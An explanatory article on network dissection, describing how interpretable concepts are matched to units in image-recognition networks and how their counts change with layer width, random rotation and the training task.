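# How the number of interpretable concepts found in neural network units depends on layer width and training task

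## Units, layer width, concepts and training tasks

A neural network that recognises images consists of layers, each made up of many small computing elements called units or neurons. Training sets the units' numerical weights through repeated small corrections over a million or more photographs, without anyone designing the individual units. Yet the pictures that activate a single unit most strongly often share a feature with a name, such as trees, table lamps or stripes. Since 2014, computer vision groups have counted such matches, at first by asking people to describe units and later with automatic methods. They have compared the counts between narrow and wide layers, shallow and deep networks, and networks trained on different tasks.

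In this work, a concept is a category that people can name and mark in an image, whether an object, a part of an object, a material, a texture, a colour or a whole scene.

### What a unit computes

The simplest kind of unit takes in several numbers and outputs one. In an example from *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), a unit receives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 from the previous layer, and its weights for these inputs are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The unit multiplies each input by its weight and adds the products, which gives 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. It then replaces any negative sum with zero and leaves a positive sum unchanged, so its output, called its activation, is 0.666.

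A convolutional unit, the main kind in the networks discussed here, computes such a sum at every position of the image, using the same weights each time. One example is unit 13 in the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, after training on photographs of places. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) presents this unit as a detector of table lamps.

Suppose the input is a photograph of a bedroom with one lamp beside the bed. Four earlier layers have already turned the photograph into a stack of grids, each 13 × 13 cells. In the original AlexNet design, a fifth-layer unit has 1,728 weights, which cover a window of 3 × 3 cells on 192 of these grids. Starting with the window in the top left corner, the unit multiplies each number in the window by its weight, adds up the products and a constant, and sets a negative result to zero. The result fills one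 cell of a new grid. The window then moves one cell at a time until all 169 cells of the new grid, called the activation map, are filled. For the bedroom photograph, most of these cells would be at or near zero, and a few, where the lamp stands, would hold large numbers.

The map can be enlarged to the size of the photograph so that it roughly marks a region of the image. A researcher can then compare that region with a hand-drawn outline of the lamp. This comparison is the basis of the scoring rule in network dissection, the main method of counting interpretable concepts.

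Each cell of the map depends on a limited patch of the photograph. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured this patch by covering 11-pixel-wide squares of the photograph one at a time and recording how much the activation changed. In the AlexNet trained on places, the patch that mattered just after the fifth convolutional layer was about 72 pixels wide on average, although the architecture would allow 195.

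The meanings of "neuron" and "unit" vary somewhat. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers call a whole feature map a channel and use "neuron" for a single cell of it. By that definition, AlexNet's fifth layer has 256 × 169 = 43,264 neurons. The studies of concept counts treat each channel as a unit, so they count 256 units in that layer. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit more broadly, as any function that turns an input into a single number, including a weighted mixture of many neurons.

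### Width and depth

The width of a layer is the number of units in it. Depth means either the number of layers in a network or the position of a given layer within it. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) introduced AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers, followed by two layers of 4,096 ordinary units each and a final layer with one output for each class.

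| Convolutional layer | Width (units) | Size of each activation map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 55 × 55 |
| 2 | 256 | 27 × 27 |
| 3 | 384 | 13 × 13 |
| 4 | 384 | 13 × 13 |
| 5 | 256 | 13 × 13 |

Width and map size are separate choices. Tripling the width of the fifth layer would give 768 maps of 13 × 13 cells, each with its own weights, so each could in principle respond to something new. Depth can also increase without any change in width. VGG-16, a later network that appears often in this literature, has 13 convolutional layers, the last with 512 units.

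### Naming objects and naming scenes

What a network learns depends on the task it is trained on. Two photograph datasets dominate the studies of concept counts, and they differ mainly in the kind of label each photograph has.

The version of ImageNet that most networks train on has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 object classes. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the dataset's makers gathered candidate photographs from Flickr and other search engines and had people check them. Each photograph has one correct label, the name of an object category, and the network's task is to produce that name.

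Places contains ordinary photographs like those in ImageNet, but labels them by scene instead of by object. For example, "elevator" is the name of an object in ImageNet, while Places has separate scenes for the elevator door, the interior and the lobby. To build the collection, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Places*, listed words that can complete the phrase "I am in a place", searched the web for each one, and asked paid workers whether a given picture showed that scene, such as a cliff. The version with 205 scene classes has about 2.4 million training photographs. The version with 365 has 1.8 million according to Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, but 1.6 million according to the papers on network dissection.

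A network trained on Places learns from scene labels alone. The bedroom photograph is labeled "bedroom", and the lamp and the bed in it are neither labeled nor outlined. When a unit in such a network responds to lamps, it has learned to do so without any lamp labels.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit that detects an object the network was not trained to name. Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places365 activates on airplanes. Places365 has five scene classes related to aviation, such as "runway" and "hangar", but pictures in these classes do not always show an airplane. A cutoff on the unit's strongest activation was enough to distinguish airliners and warplanes from other objects in ImageNet photographs, which the network had not seen in training, with 85.6% balanced accuracy,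 compared with 50% for guessing. A dog unit would be less surprising in a network trained on ImageNet, because dog breeds are among its output classes.

Some training tasks, such as restoring colour to a greyscale photograph, use no human labels. They are a useful comparison because any concepts that appear in the units were not learned from a list of category names.

More concepts may appear in a layer's units when the layer gets more units or when the network is trained on another task. Researchers long paid less attention to width than to depth. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* that extra units in a convolutional layer require a lot of computation and improve accuracy only slightly. They also concede that a plain count of concepts may favour large networks. A wider layer has more units that could match a concept,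 so some increase in the count is expected. How fast the count rises with width, and whether it stops rising, is more informative.

The effect of the training task is hard to isolate. In 2014 Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture from scratch on two image collections, reaching 57.4% accuracy on ImageNet's objects and 50.0% on the 205 scenes. Any difference between the two networks' units therefore can't be due to architecture, but it could come from the pictures, the number of pictures or the number of classes, as well as from whether the labels name objects or scenes.

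### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

"How many concepts does this layer have?" can mean at least three things. A hypothetical layer of ten units can show the differences. Four units respond to trees, two to lamps, one to stripes, and three to nothing that has a name.

Seven of the ten units match some concept. Researchers call such units detectors, although they dispute whether a match means that the unit really detects the concept. The seven units match three different concepts: tree, lamp and striped. Researchers usually call this second count the number of unique detectors, and units that share a label count once. Dividing it by the width of the layer gives the ratio of unique detectors, here 0.3. No count of labels measures the amount of information in the layer, which is what later layers, or a researcher with the right tools, could extract about the photograph from all ten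 activation maps together.

The three quantities do not always change together. For example, widening the layer by adding an exact copy of each unit doubles the number of detectors to 14, but there are still three different concepts and the layer carries no new information.

Removing the three units without a name leaves every remaining unit with a label and raises the ratio of unique detectors to 0.43, though the layer may well have lost something that the network needs. A unit can lack a name merely because the list of concepts lacks the right word. Zhou and colleagues give the corner of a room as an example of something a unit might pick out without being counted as a detector.

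Mixing the units is the most instructive change. If we replace one tree unit and one lamp unit with their sum and difference, activations of 2 and 1 become 3 and 1. No information is lost, because we can recover the original activations as (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and (3 − 1)/2 = 1. But the sum unit now responds to both trees and lamps, so neither label fits it well. Mixing all ten units in a similar reversible way may remove most of the labels. The last row of the table is for a hypothetical case in which one label survives.

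| Invented layer | Units | Detectors | Different concepts | Ratio | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0.30 | – |
| Every unit copied | 20 | 14 | 3 | 0.15 | Same |
| Unnamed units removed | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0.43 | Same or less |
| All units mixed reversibly | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | Same |

Bau and colleagues found matches for 93 different concepts among the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network trained on scenes: 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Zhou and colleagues had people label the 256 units in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, and counted 15 units for buildings and 6 for lamps. Each lamp unit responded to a different type of lamp, but a count of different concepts includes "lamp" only once and so misses these differences.

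Zhou and colleagues used a random rotation, which can be exactly reversed, to replace each of the 256 units in AlexNet's fifth layer with a mixture of all 256. The number of different concepts matched fell by 80%. They also retrained the later layers of a network trained on the 365 scenes, and accuracy was 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with mixed ones. A layer can therefore lose most of its nameable units while the network performs about as well as before, so a low count is poor evidence that a layer represents little.

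A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things, as the sum unit does to trees and lamps. Superposition is the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction that spans several units. The term in this sense comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of small networks trained on artificial data.

Superposition would produce polysemantic units, but rotation alone can also produce them, even when the features have perfectly separate directions, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. The mixed layer of ten units is an example, since it need not hold more features than units. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class superposition as a hypothesis.

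### Why researchers count

A network's inner representation is "disentangled" when its separate variables line up with separate, meaningful aspects of the image. Bau and colleagues argued in 2017 that if training produces even a partly disentangled representation, one way to understand the network is to find the disentangled parts and "simply read out the separated factors". They counted the concepts matched by single units to measure how well this approach might work.

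The established view, reported in earlier work, was that single units were no easier to interpret than random mixtures of units. If that were right, the choice to examine single units would be arbitrary, and the count would mostly reflect the list of concepts and the number of attempts. The 80% fall after rotation is evidence against this view, at least for AlexNet. But on the web page that accompanies the method, Bau, Zhou and colleagues call the observations so far "just a hint", and say that nobody yet fully understands whether or how interpretable units are evidence of a disentangled representation.

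To compare networks, Zhou and colleagues reported both the number of different concepts and the ratio of unique detectors. They used the number as their measure of interpretability because, in their view, it better reflects the diversity and coverage of what the units match. The ratio would rank a layer of 10 units that match 10 different concepts (1.0) above a layer of 200 units that match 100 different concepts (0.5).

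## Network dissection: how concepts are matched to units and counted

Both measures need a rule for deciding when a unit matches a concept. In 2014 people wrote descriptions of units by hand, but Zhou and colleagues point out that this does not scale to large networks. Network dissection automates the process. Researchers collect images with many concepts outlined, record every unit's activations on those images, and score each pair of unit and concept by how well the region where the unit activates overlaps the outlined concept. The network needs no further training. With the code that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released, dissecting one layer of AlexNet takes about 40 minutes.

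### The labeled images

The image collection is called Broden, for "broadly and densely labeled". Bau and colleagues built it by merging five existing datasets. According to their talk slides, it has 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts in six categories.

| Category | Example | Concepts | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | street | 468 | 38 |
| Object | flower | 584 | 491 |
| Part | headboard | 234 | 854 |
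| Material | metal | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | swirly | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | pink | 11 | 59,250 |

The six rows add up to 1,376, and the papers do not explain why the total is lower. Perhaps some words appear in more than one category.

Most labels are assigned pixel by pixel, but scene and texture labels cover the whole image. A program gives every pixel one of eleven common colour names. To merge the datasets, Bau and colleagues combined synonyms, ignored position words such as "left" and "top", and blocked 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for "car". They kept only labels with at least ten images. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel labelled "left front cat leg" in one of the original datasets has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden.

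The amount of evidence behind a match varies a lot between categories. A typical scene concept has only 38 images, while a typical colour appears in nearly every image in the dataset.

### From an activation map to a score

A unit in AlexNet's fifth layer produces a 13 × 13 map for each image, or about 10.7 million activations over all of Broden. Bau and colleagues set each unit's threshold so that only the top 0.5% of its activations, about 53,500 here, exceed it. That is less than one per image on average, so the unit has no active region in many images.

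Each unit has its own threshold, so a unit with generally large activations gains no advantage. But the rule also assigns an active region to units that don't respond to any nameable concept.

The map is much coarser than the labels, so bilinear interpolation enlarges it to their resolution. It fills in the pixels between the cells' centres with weighted averages of the nearest cells. The pixels at or above the unit's threshold form its active region. According to Zhou and colleagues, this region may be off by a few pixels, because what a unit responds to need not be at the centre of the patch it covers.

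The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two regions share divided by the area that at least one of them covers:

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| ÷ Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

Here M(x) is the unit's active region in image x, L(x) is the region labeled with the concept, and the bars stand for the number of pixels. Both sums run over all images that have at least one label in the concept's category. The sums for "lamp" therefore exclude a photograph that has only texture labels, since any lamps in it would not be outlined.

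Suppose that only three photographs have object labels, with these invented numbers of pixels:

| Photograph | Labeled "lamp" | Unit active | Both | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 400 | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Living room | 250 | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| Beach | 0 | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| Total | 650 | 550 | 200 | 1,000 |

The unit's IoU for "lamp" is 200 ÷ 1,000 = 0.20. The lamp it misses in the living room and its false alarm on the beach both lower the score because they add to the union but not to the overlap.

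The method repeats this calculation for every pair of unit and concept, which means more than 300,000 pairs for a layer of 256 units. A unit counts as a detector of a concept if the IoU is above 0.04. If the same unit scored 0.08 for "yellow" and 0.01 for "bed", both "lamp" and "yellow" would pass, and the unit would be labeled "lamp" because that score is higher. The number of unique detectors is the number of different labels in the layer.

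An IoU cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. When the active region and the labeled region have the same total size, a unit passes if just under 8% of each region overlaps the other. That is still well above chance, because two unrelated regions that each cover 0.5% of all pixels would have an IoU of about 0.0025. Scores are often higher than the cut-off but far from perfect. In AlexNet, a car unit scores 0.13 and a road unit 0.15, and a train unit in the much deeper ResNet-152 reaches 0.29.

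Because the 0.5% threshold limits how many pixels a unit can be active on, the IoU cut-off can also exclude a very common concept, however selective the unit is. If one colour filled 20% of all pixels in Broden, a unit active only on that colour would score at most 0.5 ÷ 20 = 0.025, which is too low to count. Bau and colleagues report that other IoU cut-offs change the number of detectors but leave the ranking of networks stable.

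### Eighty-one units, forty objects

In the AlexNet trained on 365 scene classes, 81 of the 256 units in the fifth layer match an object, but only 40 different objects are matched. For example, units 144 and 200 are both labeled "mountain", with IoUs of 0.13 and 0.11. *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, a workshop paper by Zhou, Bau and Torralba, reports the same two totals, and water is the object with the most units there.

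Some networks have a much larger share of repeated labels. The workshop paper also lists 774 object detectors for a ResNet trained on scenes, which cover 84 different objects. The ResNet has almost ten times as many object detectors as AlexNet but detects only about twice as many different objects, because most of its additional detectors repeat a label that another unit already has.

The 81 units are only the object detectors, so some of the other 175 may match a texture, a scene or another kind of concept. The papers give each unit only its best label, but the sample plotting script in the code of Bau and colleagues takes a unit's best concept in each category and counts every one that passes 0.04, so a unit can count as both an object detector and a texture detector. If the published charts come from this script, their totals across categories may count some units twice.

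### How well the labels agree with people

A high overlap does not guarantee that the label describes the unit well, so Bau and colleagues paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the labels. They used the AlexNet trained on 205 scene classes for this test.

The comparison started from the descriptions in the 2014 study. Three raters had each described a unit in a short phrase after seeing the image patches that activated it most. Zhou and colleagues took the most common phrase, or the one with the highest stated confidence if the raters disagreed. New raters then judged whether the phrase was valid, and only units that passed this check counted as interpretable.

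For these units, raters saw 15 images with the most active patches highlighted and voted on whether a phrase described most of the patches. They rated the human description and the automatic label in random order, without knowing which was which.

| Convolutional layer | Interpretable units | Human descriptions accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
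| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels do worse than the human ones in every layer, though the gap shrinks from 45 percentage points in the first layer to 20 in the fifth. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor first-layer result to Broden's vocabulary, because its colours and textures describe only a minority of the units there well. Differences in concept counts between early and late layers therefore partly reflect differences in label quality.

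Agreement also depends on the kind of concept. In the fifth layer, raters accepted 75% of the automatic labels for object units, compared with 90% of the human descriptions. For texture units, the figures were 39% and 96%. Scene units were the one kind for which raters accepted the automatic labels more often than the human descriptions (86% compared with 81%), but there were only 21 of them.

A rejected label is not always plainly wrong, because it may describe the same visual pattern as the human label at a different level. For example, one unit in the fourth layer has the automatic label "crosswalk", while people described it as "horizontal lines". Another matches the texture "chequered", but people saw windows.

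The check covers only units that people could already describe, which leaves out 62 of the 256 units in the fifth layer. It therefore can't show how often the method names a unit in which people see no common theme. The raters also saw only each unit's strongest responses, whereas the IoU is computed over the whole dataset.

### Rotating the layer

The view that single units are no easier to interpret than random mixtures of units goes back to an experiment in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). It compared the images that most strongly activated single units with those that most strongly activated random mixtures. In a network for handwritten digits, the images for a single unit seemed to share a meaningful feature, such as a straight stroke in the upper part of the digit, and so did the images for a random mixture.

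At each position in the image, the 256 activations of AlexNet's fifth layer define a point in a space with one axis for each unit. A weighted mixture of units is another direction in this space.

Bau and colleagues considered two hypotheses about why single units match concepts. The first is that most directions match some concept, so single units do too. The second is that such matches are unusual, and training has aligned concepts with individual units. Rotating the axes can distinguish between these hypotheses. Under the first, the rotated axes should match different concepts but about as many of them. Under the second, they should match fewer.

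They drew a random 256 × 256 rotation matrix, with every rotation equally likely, multiplied the activations by it, and ran network dissection on the resulting mixtures as before. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%, which is hard to reconcile with the first hypothesis but fits the second.

They also tried partial rotations, at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 of the full one. In two dimensions, if the full rotation were 90 degrees, the first would turn the axes by 18 degrees. The count fell as the axes turned further from their original directions.

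The first result came from a single network, an AlexNet trained on 205 scene categories. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on 365 scene categories and the other on ImageNet. The number of concepts fell in both networks. It fell more in the scene network, which they attributed to its higher starting number.

Their examples also suggest that the 2013 study reached the opposite conclusion because a direction can look more selective than it is when judged by only a few top images. One of the rotated mixtures looked like a consistent detector of heads in the images that activated it most, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit.

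The test compares the units with random directions, so it does not show that the units are the best directions available. The random directions still matched about a fifth as many concepts as the units did, so a small positive count is weak evidence that training has aligned concepts with units.

### What the rotation leaves intact

Multiplying by the transposed matrix undoes the rotation exactly, but a network can also learn to use the rotated layer without this reversal. Zhou and colleagues started with an AlexNet at 50.3% accuracy, froze everything up to the pooling step after the fifth layer, and retrained the three remaining layers from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones. The next layer first computes weighted sums of its inputs, so suitable weights can compensate for the rotation.

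The count therefore measures how well concepts line up with single units, not how much information the layer holds. Zhou and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales activations, lowers the count through a similar rotation.

The choice of axes can affect the network if the rotation comes before the activation function, the step that replaces negative sums with zero. The 2017 test rotated the axes after this step. Rotating them before it can destroy information. Suppose that a lamp unit and a tree unit have sums of 2 and −3. The activation function turns these into 2 and 0, which preserves the lamp's value. If we first replace the two sums with their total and their difference, we get −1 and 5, which the activation function turns into 0 and 5. But sums of 1 and −4 would also end up as 0 and 5, so later layers would receive the same input whether the lamp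 value was 2 or 1.

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested rotations on a small convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10's tiny photographs with 92% accuracy. They rotated the first layer before its activation function, froze it and retrained the rest, then did the same with each later layer in turn. Retraining could not make up for the rotations, and the error rose about as much as when the frozen layers had random, untrained weights.

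The activation function may also be why concepts align with units. It acts on each unit separately, which makes the units' axes different from all other directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls such a set of axes a privileged basis, and says that it makes features more likely to align with units but does not guarantee it.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, put this explanation to a direct test. They repeated the rotation experiment on three networks trained on ImageNet:

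- In an ordinary ResNet-50, where an activation function follows each block of layers, the count fell with rotation, as it had in AlexNet.
- In a ResNet-50 retrained without that activation function, the count at the same place stayed constant.
- In a ConvNeXt, a newer design that has no activation function there either, the count went up.

The two networks without the activation function also had far fewer units that matched a concept before any rotation. This supports the idea that the activation function aligns concepts with single units. It also makes architectures harder to compare, because a low count may occur when units are measured at a point with no activation function, even if the layer doesn't lack concepts.

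### The 2020 version

Bau and colleagues changed the method in 2020 in several ways that affect the counts.

| | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Active region | Top 0.5% of positions | Top 1% of positions |
| Source of the concept regions | Existing labels, mostly human outlines | A segmentation network, plus a rule for colours |
| Test images | Broden | Places365 images held out from training |
| Number of concepts | 1,197 | 1,825 |
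| Categories | Scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures, colours | Objects, parts, materials, colours |
| IoU cut-off | 0.04 | 0.04 |

A segmentation network is trained to mark which pixels belong to which concept. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) use one instead of the labeled dataset because it lets them test a network on the kind of images that network was trained on, and because it also works for networks that generate pictures, for which no human outlines exist.

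The segmentation network's labels are a less reliable standard. Its mean IoU is 23.4% on objects, 28.8% on parts and 54.2% on materials, so when a unit disagrees with it, either may be wrong. The airplane unit in VGG-16 did well on ImageNet photographs but has an IoU of only 9.0% when measured against these labels.

The larger vocabulary is also less of an expansion than its size suggests. The number of object classes fell from 584 to 335, while the number of parts rose from 234 to 1,452. Most of the new parts are halves of objects rather than components like wheels or headboards. Bau and colleagues added four parts for every object class, for its top, bottom, left and right halves, which makes 1,340 parts if all 335 classes have them. A unit that responds to the upper half of a bed could therefore get a part label in 2020 that did not exist in 2017.

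For these reasons, the 2020 count of 93 concepts in VGG-16's last convolutional layer is not directly comparable with any count from 2017. Even the counts of object classes alone, 51 of the 93 in VGG-16 and 40 in AlexNet, are based on different thresholds, images and lists of possible names, as well as different networks.

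## Widening AlexNet from 256 to 2,048 units

The AlexNet that matches 40 objects and the ResNet that matches 84 differ in depth and design as well as width, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of width. In a more direct test in 2017, Bau and colleagues tripled the width of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer and trained the network on the 365 scene classes of Places. The wider layer matched more concepts than the standard one, but layers of 1,024 and 2,048 units brought no significant further increase. They called the experiment preliminary.

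### The widened networks

In the standard AlexNet, a pooling step shrinks the fifth layer's maps from 13 × 13 to 6 × 6 cells before they reach the two layers of 4,096 units each. These layers are fully connected, so every unit has a separate weight for each input.

Bau and colleagues removed the fully connected layers and widened the fifth layer from 256 units to 768. They then added global average pooling, which replaces each unit's map with the average of its 169 cells. Each scene's score is a weighted sum of the 768 averages.

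Suppose four of the 169 cells in a lamp unit's map for the bedroom photograph have an activation of 50 and the rest are zero. The average is 200 ÷ 169 ≈ 1.18. If the unit's weight for "bedroom" is 0.5, it adds 0.59 to the bedroom score. The lamp's position no longer matters, because the unit affects the final layer only through this average.

This network is called AlexNet-GAP-Wide. In the extended paper, Zhou and colleagues add AlexNet-GAP-WideAll, which also has three times as many units in the second, third and fourth layers.

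| | Standard | GAP-Wide | GAP-WideAll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 (units) | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Layer 2 | 256 | 256 | 768 |
| Layer 3 | 384 | 384 | 1,152 |
| Layer 4 | 384 | 384 | 1,152 |
| Layer 5 | 256 | 768 | 768 |
| Between layer 5 and the scene scores | Two layers of 4,096 units | Average of each map | Average of each map |
| Accuracy relative to standard | – | About 0.5 points lower | About 0.5 points higher |

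### The measured counts

The wider fifth layer in GAP-Wide had many more detectors and unique detectors than the standard one. The 2017 paper shows both results as bar charts without numbers on the bars, and the project page by Bau and colleagues lists the wide networks without their counts. The charts' axes end at 400 detectors and 120 unique detectors, so the counts for the layer's 768 units cannot be higher.

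These limits show that the ratio of unique detectors fell. Even with 120 different concepts, the wide layer would have a ratio of 120 ÷ 768 ≈ 0.16. The standard layer reaches the same ratio with its 40 objects alone (40 ÷ 256 ≈ 0.16), and the textures, scenes and other concepts it matches raise its ratio further.

The size of the rise is less certain. Another chart in the 2017 paper compares AlexNets trained on different tasks. The standard Places365 network has the most unique detectors in that chart, and the scale ends at 100. If each scale stops at the first mark above the tallest bar, the standard layer matched between 80 and 100 different concepts and the wide one between 100 and 120. The count would then have risen by at most half while the width tripled. This estimate is a guess based on how charts are usually drawn.

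Random variation between training runs probably doesn't explain the rise. Zhou and colleagues trained the standard AlexNet three more times on the 205 scene classes, each time from different random starting weights, and found similar numbers of detectors and unique detectors. They do not report repeated runs of the wide networks.

For GAP-WideAll, Zhou and colleagues report more unique detectors in all the convolutional layers. For the fifth layers with 1,024 and 2,048 units, both papers say only that the number of unique concepts did not rise significantly. Neither paper gives counts or a statistical test, so "significantly" is presumably informal, and the number may have risen slightly.

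### Why the count might stop rising

Both papers suggest that the plateau may occur because AlexNet cannot separate more concepts, or because additional concepts would not help it recognise scenes. Two other possible explanations are that the list of labels has no more concepts for the units to match, and that the extra units repeat concepts the layer already has. More than one of these explanations could be true.

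AlexNet's limited capacity may explain the plateau. A wider fifth layer computes more weighted sums, but from the same fourth-layer maps. If those maps barely distinguish a sofa from a bed, more units in the fifth layer may not help much. If this explanation is right, widening the earlier layers or making the network deeper should raise the plateau. The papers do not test wider earlier layers, since they report 1,024 and 2,048 units only for the fifth layer. There is some support for the effect of depth, since the ResNet with 84 objects has 2,048 units in its last convolutional layer, as many as the widest AlexNet.

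The number of concepts may level off because the task has no use for more. A network trained to name scenes, for example, may have little use for a unit that separates two breeds of dog. If usefulness sets the limit, the plateau should depend mainly on the training task, and a better network trained on the same scenes should level off at a similar number. The ResNet's 84 objects are evidence against a strict version of this explanation, because they suggest that learning scenes can produce more than twice as many object labels as the standard AlexNet has. But a deeper network may also be able to use concepts that AlexNet can't, which would make it hard to separate the limits of the task from those of the network.

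If Broden's list of concepts limits the number of concepts found, a longer or more detailed list should make that number rise again, and people should be able to describe many of the units that have no label.

The 768-unit layer matched at most about a tenth of Broden's 1,197 concepts. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a critique of this line of work, reports that even in a ResNet, only about a quarter of the listed concepts match any unit.

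Still, many of the 1,197 labels may be too rare, or cover regions too small, for any unit to reach an IoU of 0.04 with them. The extra units may also respond to things more specific than the labels. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to the leg of a wooden stool, which would have a low IoU with "chair" and might not count as a detector.

If new units mostly match concepts that the layer already detects, the total number of detectors should keep rising with width while the number of unique detectors stays level. The 2017 paper charts both numbers for 768 units, but it mentions only the unique concepts for 1,024 and 2,048 units, omitting the totals needed to check this prediction.

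Repetition is certainly common in other wide layers. Zhou, Bau and colleagues, in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, a workshop talk, also give counts for networks trained on ImageNet:

| Network | Trained on | Object detectors | Different objects | Detectors per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Places | 81 | 40 | 2.0 |
| ResNet | Places | 774 | 84 | 9.2 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 | 2.3 |
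| ResNet | ImageNet | 858 | 75 | 11.4 |

Two units can share a label without being duplicates, as with the units for different types of lamp. Determining whether they respond alike requires comparing their activations directly.

### A sampling model of repeated labels

A simple model, which does not come from the papers, illustrates how repetition alone could produce a rise followed by a plateau.

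Suppose that each object detector draws its label at random from a pool of K equally likely objects. One draw misses a particular object, say "lamp", with probability 1 − 1/K. All n draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/K)ⁿ, so at least one detector has the label with probability 1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ. Adding this up over all K objects gives the expected number of different ones:

K(1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ)

The standard AlexNet has 81 object detectors, which cover 40 different objects. This fits a pool of about 50 objects, with each detector equally likely to match any of them, since 50 × (1 − 0.98⁸¹) ≈ 40.3. If the number of detectors triples with the width, to 243, the formula gives 49.6 objects, so more detectors would add almost no new ones.

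Real labels, however, are not equally common. In the workshop paper, Zhou and colleagues report that airplane has the most detectors in the ResNet trained on Places, and that dog has the most in both networks trained on ImageNet. For the ResNet trained on ImageNet, an even split would give each object about 11 detectors, but the chart's scale runs to 150.

The last column of the next table therefore uses an uneven pool of 120 objects. Twenty common objects share 70% of the draws equally, and 100 rare ones share the other 30%. These numbers are invented, but the pool also gives about 40 different objects for 81 detectors.

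| Width | Object detectors, if proportional to width | Different objects, even pool of 50 | Different objects, uneven pool of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 81 | 40 | 40 |
| 768 | 243 | 50 | 72 |
| 1,024 | 324 | 50 | 82 |
| 2,048 | 648 | 50 | 106 |

With the even pool, the count rises by about a quarter and then levels off, although the pool of concepts is the same at every width. The papers describe this pattern, and a rise of a quarter is within the rough range that the charts suggest. The comparison is loose because the model covers only objects, while the charts cover all categories. Still, a higher count in the 768-unit layer is not by itself evidence that widening gave AlexNet access to new concepts, since the extra units may just have drawn more labels from the same pool.

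The uneven pool makes the plateau harder to explain, because rare objects keep turning up as the layer grows and the count rises by almost half between 768 and 2,048 units. Bau and colleagues are unlikely to have called such a rise insignificant. If the real labels are about this uneven, either the pool has few rare objects that AlexNet can detect or the number of detectors stops growing in proportion to width. The total number of detectors at 2,048 units would help decide between these.

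The model also treats units as independent, whereas a network trains them together. A second lamp unit may add little to accuracy, so training would favour new concepts and the count would rise faster than in the model. Or many units may learn the same few easy patterns, and the count would rise more slowly. The estimate of 50 objects also comes from a single layer. It can't be a general property of scene training or of Broden, because drawing from only 50 objects could never produce the 84 found in the ResNet.

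### What else changed with the width

The networks with 256 and 768 units differ both in the width of the fifth layer and in what follows it. In the original design, the part of the network after the fifth layer would have about 56 million weights for 365 scenes. In GAP-Wide, that part has 768 × 365 = 280,320 weights, about 200 times fewer. Tripling the fifth layer adds fewer than a million weights to that layer, if each unit keeps its original 1,728.

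The later layers influence what the fifth layer learns. In the standard network, 4,096 units can recombine the fifth layer's activations before the network classifies the scene. In GAP-Wide, each unit contributes directly to the scene scores through its average activation. Training might therefore favour units that are useful on their own, such as units for beds or trees, which would raise the number of matches even at the same width. The difference in later layers could also lower the number of matches.

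A network with average pooling and the original 256 units would separate the two effects, but neither paper reports one. The similar accuracy doesn't separate them either, since removing the fully connected layers may have lowered accuracy and widening the fifth layer may have raised it by about as much.

This problem is less likely to affect the plateau than the initial rise, because the networks with 768, 1,024 and 2,048 units presumably all use average pooling and differ only in width. But all of them are AlexNets trained on Places365, and the plateau could occur at a different width, or not at all, for another architecture or task.

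The measure is also biased towards large networks, as Zhou and colleagues concede, because an additional unit can increase the number of unique detectors but never reduce it. Even randomly rotated axes matched some concepts in the standard AlexNet. Rotating the 768-unit layer in the same way would show how much of its higher count such matches could explain.

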